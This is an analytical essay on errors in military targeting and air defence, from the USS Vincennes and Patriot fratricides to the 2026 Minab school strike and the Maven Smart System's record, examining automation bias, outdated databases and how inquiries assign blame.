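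Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and concluded that no mix-up had occurred on the data link between ships. This does not exclude Dotterway's account, which depends on the other number, 4474, and Fogarty's own time line supports part of it. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported for the Airbus. But the petty officer who made most of the reports of descent remembered that the number had changed while the Airbus was more than 30 miles away, so he had less reason to ask for the old one.

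Two Navy medical specialists suggested another explanation for his reports, "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort new information to fit that expectation. Fogarty thought the petty officer might also have read out distances, which were falling, and that his listeners mistook them for altitudes. Ding cites later studies that put more weight on information overload and awkward displays than on collective bias.

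### Choices made years before

A clearer display would have made several of these mistakes less likely. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, argued for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about the indicator, but he lost the argument. By his account, the Navy reviewed the written software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

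Training and organisation mattered too. The Vincennes deployed at short notice and missed two exercises that normally prepared ships for the Gulf. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. The officer's less experienced replacement had not finished qualifying for the post. Crist thought the change removed a second check on the petty officers' reports. Three other crew members agreed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had concluded this independently.

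The senior officers disagreed about whether better information would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably made no difference, because an unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and kept approaching would still have counted as hostile. He still recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays when he and Crowe attributed the mistakes to the crew.

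### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

Patriot is a ground-based American system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no air defence role, but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* reports that the Patriot battery mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. According to a passage from the ministry's summary, which a user reposted in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the criteria in Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the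 world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent to land. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A working transponder might still have saved the Tornado. Defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the transponder's failure had contributed to the accident. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had probably failed because it lost power, but had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. Neither they nor the missile battery's crew therefore had any warning that it had failed.

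FlightGlobal also reported that the battery was operating in "autonomous mode", a term that is easy to misread today. It seems to mean that the battery was working without its normal connections to other units, because people still decided whether to fire. Ding quotes the British inquiry's finding that they had about one minute to decide.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it. About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the software classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into a false missile track. This is the shootdown that Ding concedes normal accident theory can explain, since designers would have struggled to foresee it.

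The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three shortfalls behind these incidents. The transponder system for telling friend from foe had performed very badly. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The board thought this reliance on automation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war that took place.

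The board reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. If those nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft lost were Patriot's only targets, 2 of 11, or 18%, were friendly, even though the losses amounted to only about one in 20,000 sorties. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles, the same two errors would have been 2 of 902, or about 0.2%. A crew in Kuwait therefore had less reason to trust the word "missile" on the screen than a crew under mass attack would have had with the same software.

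The crews' trust in the software meets the definition of automation bias, but the Army had trained them to trust it. They also had only one minute and little to check the software against, because the transponder was silent and their links to other units were weak. People higher up had more warning. Tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody corrected the fault or covered it in training. The transponder system had also performed poorly in many exercises. The Army Research Laboratory's investigation of the shootdowns began with the operators' alertness and discipline, and ended by warning against blaming them too much.

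The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but that has its own risks. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A crew that stops to check every classification could let another missile through. Separate settings for different wars would address the board's finding more directly than a general instruction to be sceptical.

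### False warnings of nuclear attack

On three occasions in the late Cold War, officers doubted a warning and were right. On 9 November 1979, screens in American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training tape had entered the live warning system. Ding adds in *Machine Failing* that a circuit failed briefly at a ground station at the same time, a coincidence that would have been hard to predict. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers had contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch.

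On 3 June 1980 warning screens again showed incoming missiles, but the number kept changing and differed between command centres. Bomber crews started their engines while duty officers checked with the sensor stations, which had detected nothing. The false alarm recurred three days later. Both were caused by a failing chip in a communications device. The device constantly sent test messages with the number of missiles set to zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits.

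On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite-warning centre when the system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The cause was probably sunlight reflecting off high clouds into the satellite's sensors. Petrov later said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Soviet ground radars detected nothing, but he had reported the false alarm before they could have detected incoming missiles.

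Sagan's dispute with the high-reliability school depends on what stopped each incident, which varied. In 1979 and 1980, officers followed a procedure that required them to check with the sensor stations, as the high-reliability school would hope. In 1983, much depended on the judgment of the man on duty. A more obedient officer might have passed the warning on as genuine, although his superiors could still have waited for the radars.

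### What made doubt possible

The American warning officers had sources that did not depend on the faulty part. A bad chip in a communications device could not make missiles appear on a radar hundreds of miles away. The 1980 error was also easy to suspect, because no real attack would make the missile count fluctuate that way. The officers could also take precautions that were easy to undo, such as having bomber crews start their engines, which could be switched off again.

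Rogers also had a second source, the USS Sides, about 18 miles away. Crew members on the Sides thought the contact was a regular Iranian passenger flight, and the captain judged it no threat to his own ship, partly because of the distance at which it would pass. The published timeline does not show either opinion reaching Rogers. The Vincennes had mainly sent the Sides the report of an F-14. Delay also exposed Rogers to a danger that an officer checking with a radar station did not face. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked the USS Stark by mistake the year before, and commanders had told their captains that they need not wait for someone to shoot first.

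What people expected mattered in every case. The Vincennes crew had been warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend and knew that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. The crew therefore had some reason to think of a fighter first. Petrov also judged the data by what he expected an attack to look like. This happened to lead him to the right conclusion, but if the five missiles had been real, textbooks might now cite his reasoning as an example of scenario fulfilment.

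### How far to trust an inquiry

The strongest argument for accident inquiries is that they can correct what everyone involved believes. Before Fogarty's team read the tapes, the Pentagon had told the public roughly what the crew remembered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first described an aircraft that was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. Without the recordings, an inquiry might have confirmed this account.

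Hindsight is hard to avoid, because an investigator who knows that the contact was an Airbus will notice every clue that pointed to one. The best protection is evidence from before the accident. Three weeks after the shootdown, Congress's General Accounting Office published a report criticising the testing of Aegis. The report relied on interviews from September 1987 to March 1988, so its criticism did not come from hindsight. Ding uses it to show that the Navy's tests were unrealistic, because crews could predict which direction threats would come from and when they would start. This doesn't prove that better tests would have prevented the shootdown.

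The organisations that run inquiries also have their own interests. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that the findings would clear Aegis and blame its operators. The final report did clear Aegis, but found that nobody had been negligent. Crist issued the air warfare adviser a private letter of censure, but Crowe recommended against it and the Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw it. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page report and none to RCA. He thinks military boards tend to avoid examining the design process because the operators who staff them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. Ding also has a theory to support, and his interviews with engineers who lost arguments decades ago may be affected by hindsight.

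Even a perfectly honest inquiry would cover only one event. Fogarty could say that more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf, but not how often a crew had mistaken one for a fighter and realised in time. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the Vincennes crew was unusually careless or unlucky. The nuclear cases have the opposite problem, since they are all false alarms that somebody caught. They show that human checks can work, but not how often they would fail.

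### From written rules to learned ones

Some of this carries over directly to systems that learn from data. An analyst can type a wrong label into a modern platform as easily as a sailor typed "F-14" onto the large screen, and everyone who later sees the label may mistake it for the system's own finding. The Patriot arithmetic applies to any classifier that looks for something rare. Armies can still buy software whose known faults nobody fixes.

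Learned systems differ from older ones most in how people diagnose and repair them. The British board could examine Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. A neural network has no written criteria to examine, so investigators can record its inputs and outputs as fully as Aegis recorded altitude and still not know why it classified an aircraft as a missile. Retraining may correct that error and introduce others.

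Errors may also be harder to notice, because current AI often fails by producing something plausible and false, as Kahn and colleagues point out. The duty officers of 1980 were lucky that the fault produced absurd numbers. A believable report of an attack from a model, with a consistent count and a fluent summary of the evidence, would have given them less reason to phone and check.

Unlike Fogarty, developers can run a learned model on thousands of recorded flights and count its mistakes, including those that would have harmed nobody. If the recordings resemble the conditions of the next war, this gives developers the error rate that accident inquiries lack, but they still can't learn from it what a tired crew would do with the model's output.

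## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An Air Force general submitted a report on the strike in April, but Pentagon officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report does not seem to have been published by early December. Unlike the Vincennes shootdown, the Minab strike therefore has no published inquiry, and nearly everything the public knows about its causes comes from unnamed officials. Their accounts mostly agree, but several reporters may have spoken to the same few people, so matching stories are not always independent confirmation.

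### The strike and its victims

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. When the news reached Minab, the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. At 10:15 Iranian state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the strike at around 10:45, and Iran's Mehr News Agency at about 11:15. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were still at the school.

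The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound in total. Hindustan Times, citing a Bloomberg investigation from September, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. The Associated Press could not verify the number.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. In March, an official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had pointed to the same conclusion within a week. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States did it, though he later said old intelligence or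 a mistake might have been responsible.

The death tolls differ partly because Iran has published no full list of names. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified at least 157 of the dead. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or under, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars thinks the total lies between 157 and 168. According to the Associated Press, Iranian state media put the total at 168. According to Cohen, they reported 168 children and 14 adults, which would make 182, the total in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Other early reports gave at least 165 (Michigan Public) and at least 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer). In June the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, gave an estimate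 of nearly 200 dead, including 120 children. The Airwars minimum is the best supported figure because Airwars has identified each person counted, but the true number could be higher.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The building was once part of the base. A New York Times analysis of satellite images, carried by TribLive, found that roads still connected the building to the base in 2013, but that it had been partitioned off by September 2016. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International for similar dates. Later images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The building's separation from the base is the best-supported part of the account because outsiders can check it against the images.

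Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). The Associated Press also reports that the school was inside the same walled compound as the base, but fenced off from it. An active base next door would explain why planners attacked the compound, but not why they treated the school as part of it.

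Officials describe a case of mistaken identity rather than a missile aimed at the base that went astray. According to Newser, the Washington Post reported that the school was on an American target list, and the New York Times reported that Centcom set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

At least one American analyst had noticed the change. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst entered remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool not linked to the official target database, and commanders never received them. One source dated the remarks to 2019. An official separately told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the people developing targets did not know about it. It is therefore fairly well established that an analyst noticed something, but less clear what he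 or she wrote. The Los Angeles Times refers to remarks on "changes at the site", whereas the Associated Press's official describes an analyst who recognised a school. A later reader could have dismissed a note about a new wall much more easily than one that plainly identified a school.

According to unnamed sources cited by the Los Angeles Times, staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years without correcting the database. If they are right, the missing link between the two systems cannot be the whole explanation, because later reviewers had their own chances to see the school. A letter published by Senator Kaine's office also criticizes the department for repeatedly revalidating the school as a target, but it relies on public reporting for the analyst's warning, so it adds little independent support.

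### MIDB and MARS

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. The DIA, which runs MIDB, is replacing it with the more automated Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). Both are now in use, but the Los Angeles Times reports that the full move to MARS is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. MIDB is still the authoritative source under Pentagon targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026. At least two other systems in which analysts record what they see in imagery have historically not been connected to MIDB.

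These weaknesses are better documented than most of the chain, because they appear in a public audit and in a doctrine document that Bloomberg reviewed. They also predate the current generation of AI. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the agencies began to update several thousand targets there. Updating the most critical ones took more than a year.

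MIDB supports both the target lists and the no-strike lists, so a single error in it could affect both, which would be a common-cause failure. If the database described the school as a naval building, a planner who compared the two lists might find no disagreement between them.

Old imagery, the detail reporters repeat most often, explains less about the strike than it first seems to. The New York Times, as cited by the Los Angeles Times, found that targeting staff were using images that nobody had updated in seven years. Those images would date from about 2019, at least two years after the wall went up, so unless they were poor, they should have shown a building cut off from the base. Whether the images were old or new, somebody still had to compare them with earlier ones or ask why a naval building had its own entrance.

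### Checks in the last days

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a briefing that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, hundreds of them preplanned (U.S. Army, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). The fullest retelling of Bloomberg's September investigation, in the New Indian Express, reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If they had four days, a single board working round the clock would have had under six minutes per target. A real staff divides the work, but even ten boards would have had less than an hour per target.

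Commanders could have ordered target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did review its targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that nobody has established whether the review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was Project Maven's founding director, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Commanders may therefore have had few qualified staff to do the vetting, even if they ordered it.

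The most serious allegation against the commanders comes from CNN's sources, who say that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". Common Dreams, relaying the original CNN story, attributes this to three sources and adds that the warnings called for the intelligence to be vetted again. As reported, the warnings concerned the targets in general, and no source claims that a commander was told about a school in Minab.

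This is hard to reconcile with another of Bloomberg's findings, that confidence in the site's military classification remained high throughout the review. Both could be true if senior officers received the warnings while imagery specialists, targeteers and lawyers worked from files that did not mention them. If the reviewers also saw the warnings, their confidence is much harder to excuse. The published accounts don't establish who saw the warnings.

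Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Centcom's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one, according to The New Indian Express, and no member of the team reviewed the Minab site. At the Pentagon, Hegseth shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had been updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped this work and that staff already knew the list was out of date. He is one of the few people to speak about the causes under his own name, though he has a stake in showing that the center mattered. It is uncertain whether a full team would have found the school. Ten people could not have examined 1,000 sites closely in a few days, but they might have started with buildings near homes and roads, such as this one.

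The last reported link is that some people at Centcom expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials who described the internal investigation to Bloomberg. Nobody has named the people at Centcom or published evidence that any of them skipped a check because of that expectation.

### What Maven did with the site

Nobody disputes that the military used Maven heavily in the campaign. Klare reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, adds that the Claude model inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The similarity between this figure and Caine's 1,000 strikes doesn't prove that Maven suggested the school. A system can "suggest" a target by finding a new one in imagery, by ranking one that analysts entered years ago, or by retrieving it when a planner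 asks for naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz, and the figure doesn't distinguish between these.

The evidence makes it unlikely that Maven discovered the site. The site had been classified as military years before the war, and according to a New York Times report relayed by Gizmodo, the DIA had labelled the school as a target and passed this to Centcom. Officials told the Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the compound would have been a deliberate target on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, but his sources inferred this partly from how the military usually selects targets. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the blogger dolos gives a more detailed account, which he says is an assumption, in which the whole base had an MIDB entry and an old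 contingency plan included an aim point on what later became the school.

Maven probably did play some part. The New Indian Express describes the old classification entering the system, which then helped planners integrate information and set priorities. Most likely, Maven carried an existing record, but it is unknown whether it also moved that record up the list. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*. A log showing when the site entered the first day's list, and whether a person or a ranking put it there, would be enough to answer them.

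### Three accounts of the blame

Albergotti's sources blame people, saying that analysts failed to recognise changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The officials cited by Bloomberg accept that the intelligence was wrong, but say that some Centcom personnel relied too much on AI to catch such errors. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data Maven uses or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake.

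These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Albergotti's sources explain how a false description got into the database and stayed there, while Bloomberg's officials try to explain why nobody removed it in February. Palantir is describing its own duties, and a staff could rely far too heavily on its software even if the software did everything the company had promised.

The main disagreement is over whether people checked less because they had Maven. If they did, and took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was current, that would be automation bias. Albergotti published in March, six months before Bloomberg's investigation, so his sources were responding to the early speculation that a language model had picked out a school, not to this claim. Their account has held up well on that earlier point.

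Each account also suits the people who give it. Palantir has contracts to protect, and Pentagon officials may find it easier to talk about how staff use software than about commanders who ignored warnings. The officials' claim has the advantage that investigators could learn whether it was true from the staff interviews they conducted. But Centcom has restricted access to the interview material, so outsiders cannot tell whether one officer or thirty reported trusting Maven to find stale data.

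Even if thirty did, someone would have to explain where they got the idea. Palantir's statement implies that Maven was not meant to find bad intelligence. The DIA maintained the database, and Centcom used the result. An integrator should have made sure that the people at the screens knew what Maven did not check, but no published account identifies who had that job.

### Would it have happened anyway?

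The false record would have existed even without AI, so the Minab error could have happened without a language model. American forces made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply agency, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved.

If Maven made it possible to prepare 1,000 targets in days, a staff without it might have prepared fewer, and the school might not have been struck that morning. That depends on the site's priority: a naval base about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz would probably rank high in any opening attack on Iran, with or without software, though a building on its edge might not. The most defensible conclusion is that the misidentification could have happened without AI, but AI may have contributed to the timing of the strike.

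The timing of the strike mattered because the school was already sending its pupils home. One father heard the explosions about ten minutes after collecting his son. If the missiles had come the next day, when schools were closed across the country, they would probably have destroyed a nearly empty building. Fewer strikes on the first day could have saved many of the children, though only by luck, even if nobody had ever corrected the record.

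A slower pace would also have left time to check, but the building had passed several reviews in peacetime, when nobody was in a hurry. More time helps only if somebody uses it to check whether the old description is still true. If the "several thousand" targets in the North Korean effort meant 3,000, and the work took twelve months, then checking 1,000 Iranian targets as thoroughly would have taken about four. Commanders could have avoided holding up every strike for that long by hitting the sites with recent intelligence first and postponing the rest, which required no new technology. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, this was the last point at which a single decision could have removed the school from the first day's list.

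Linked databases might have brought the 2019 remarks to the people who developed the target. How much this would have helped depends on the kind of link. If it had copied the remarks into a comment field, a targeteer with a few minutes per site might never have opened it. If it had suspended the target until somebody resolved the discrepancy, the error would have been much harder to pass on. Dulac and colleagues recommend this kind of interlock, but each remark would halt a target until a person had time to read it, and analysts make many remarks, most of them presumably about trivial changes. Some people might also have cleared the school anyway, given that reviews had failed to correct the record. Still, of the three changes, a link that blocked the target seems the most likely to have prevented the strike, because it would have acted on the one warning that reportedly concerned this building.

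### Would more AI have caught it?

Albergotti calls the error one "that AI would not be likely to make", because software can take in far more information than human analysts. He points out that a simple internet search could have found the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The Los Angeles Times reports that targeting experts have proposed automatically checking each target against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. The Pentagon announced a similar AI project in June.

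The proposal is sensible, and it is much more modest than the claim that AI would have avoided the error. The clues were public, and looking up coordinates on a map is easy for a computer and hardly needs AI. It is also a different task from recognising vehicles in drone footage, so Maven's reported accuracy at identifying objects (60%, against 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times) is weak evidence of how well such a check would work.

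But the military already had AI in February, and the error still got through. By Albergotti's own account, the military could compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but a human reviewer usually had to notice an anomaly first and ask for the comparison. Nobody knows whether anyone asked for one for Minab. A tool that runs only when somebody is suspicious will not catch an error in a file that everyone trusts. The important change would be to run the check automatically on every target, whether the software is simple or sophisticated.

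An invented example shows how much work this might take. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are misdescribed, and the tool flags 8 of them along with 10% of the 990 correct ones. Staff then have 107 flags to examine, of which 99 are false alarms. At two hours per flag, this takes 214 hours, or about 11 hours for each of 20 analysts. Even a staff in a great hurry could manage that, and it would remove most of the errors. The remaining two would be more dangerous than before if people came to treat unflagged targets as verified. The calculation also assumes that nobody has falsified the public sources. If Iran learned that a school on an online map could delay an American strike, it would have a reason to mark its barracks as schools, and analysts would have to treat a flag as a reason to look again, not as proof.

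A source told Bloomberg that, since the strike, Palantir has built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This does not contradict Palantir's statement that finding such deficiencies was not its responsibility, since a company can add a function it was not obliged to provide. But it does suggest that the checks some Centcom staff had expected were feasible, even though the software did not yet perform them.

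No published test shows whether the tools work. Running them on the Minab file would prove little by itself, because the developers knew what the answer should be. A better test would mix old target files that later proved wrong with others that proved right, remove anything dated after the strike decision, and count both the misses and the false alarms. Tools that only compare one MIDB entry with another will repeat the weakness of the no-strike check. To catch another error like the one at Minab, they would need the analysts' remarks, recent imagery and public maps, and no strike on a flagged target could go ahead until somebody had answered the flag.

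## What records of AI-assisted targeting show

To find out how often software contributes to mistakes, somebody has to count strikes, errors and deaths across whole campaigns, because a single strike can't show this, however well documented it is. Armed forces and their contractors have published a good deal about how quickly AI helps them choose targets, but very little about how often those targets are wrong.

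### Maven's staffing figures

The best-known figure about the Maven Smart System concerns staffing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell handled time-critical targets, and many people consider it the most efficient in American military history. The paper draws on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on a visit to one exercise.

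Probasco does not define "performance". She seems to mean how many targets a cell handles and how quickly, and she gives no error rate for either cell. The corps developed its version of Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. If the corps matched the Iraq cell in these exercises, it did so without a real enemy trying to deceive it. The figure of 20 also leaves out the engineers behind the software, who came from at least 21 companies.

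Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) excerpts a March 2026 interview in which Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made a newer claim. Sankar, who has a commercial interest in the claim, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By these numbers, the labour per target fell by a factor of at least 1,300. Someone working 12 hours a day would have had about five minutes per target, which seems plausible only if Sankar left out the analysts who had built the target files over many years.

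Another figure began as a goal and was later reported as a capability. In 2024 Probasco wrote that army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, and C4ISRNET also called this a goal. By March 2026, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported it as something Maven could already do, based on a speech by the head of the agency that ran the program. His quoted words closely match Probasco's description, so he may have been repeating the goal rather than reporting a test result. If 20 people shared the work, 1,000 decisions an hour would leave them 72 seconds for each decision.

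### How well Maven recognises objects

In tests published in 2024, Maven scored 60% for identifying objects, against 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its accuracy could fall below 30% in bad conditions. Airwars says snow, dense foliage and decoys cause problems, and links the lowest scores to deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can quickly change how the ground looks. The first generation of models, which the military fielded from 2017, also scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%. Those older figures come from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

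Public accounts of the 2024 tests don't give the number of images or the rate of false alarms. Suppose a test set contains 100 missile launchers and 1,000 civilian trucks, and the program finds 60 of the launchers. It would score 60% whether it mislabelled five trucks as launchers or 200. A commander would worry about the 40 missed launchers, but the danger to civilians comes from the mislabelled trucks. The figures also compare Maven alone with analysts alone, although soldiers use the two together, and the combination could score above or below 84%.

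No newer comparison seems to be public, but the software has probably improved. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it. The developers revised Maven in 90-day cycles, each tied to a military exercise, much as Ding recommends in *Machine Failing*. The 60% figure is poor evidence of how well Maven recognised objects over Iran in 2026, and without a newer one, outsiders cannot tell how much the software has improved.

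Better recognition would not prevent every mistaken strike. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was inside it, which a recognition score does not measure.

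### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The only public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival seems to be the Somalia analysis in the same investigation, which Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny relays the results, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

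| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Minimum civilian deaths** | 25 | 79 |
| **Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries** | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| **Minimum deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise of about a third in that rate.

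Even this smaller rise could be chance. One in 7 of the earlier strikes is only about 9 strikes, and 1 in 5 of the later ones is about 31. If the risk had not changed, a gap at least this wide would still appear about a quarter of the time. The death counts are even harder to interpret, because one strike can kill many people.

### What else changed in Somalia

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, American forces could strike only with near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and they had to show that the target threatened the United States. Afterwards they could attack anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, with less vetting by other agencies, according to The Nation. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now!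 that the new rules had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military used more private contractors.

The rules changed during the "before" period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The War Horse, using Airwars data, counts 19 strikes in all of 2016. If it counted the way Shabibi did, roughly 45 of his 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017, many of them presumably under the looser rules. His baseline therefore mixes two policies. A better baseline would be April to November 2017, when the looser rules applied but Maven had not yet arrived, though it would contain even fewer strikes.

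The surge in strikes also began without Maven. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number in the year before, and most of that year had passed by December 2017. Strikes rose sharply again in 2025, when Defense Secretary Hegseth dropped the requirement for White House approval of strikes outside formal war zones. The United States carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, against a previous record of 63, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). US Africa Command (AFRICOM) linked the increase to Hegseth's order.

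Still, Maven may have led to some of the extra strikes after 2017, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. If so, deaths per strike would understate its effect. A force that doubles its strikes at the same error rate kills twice as many people by mistake, but its deaths per strike don't change.

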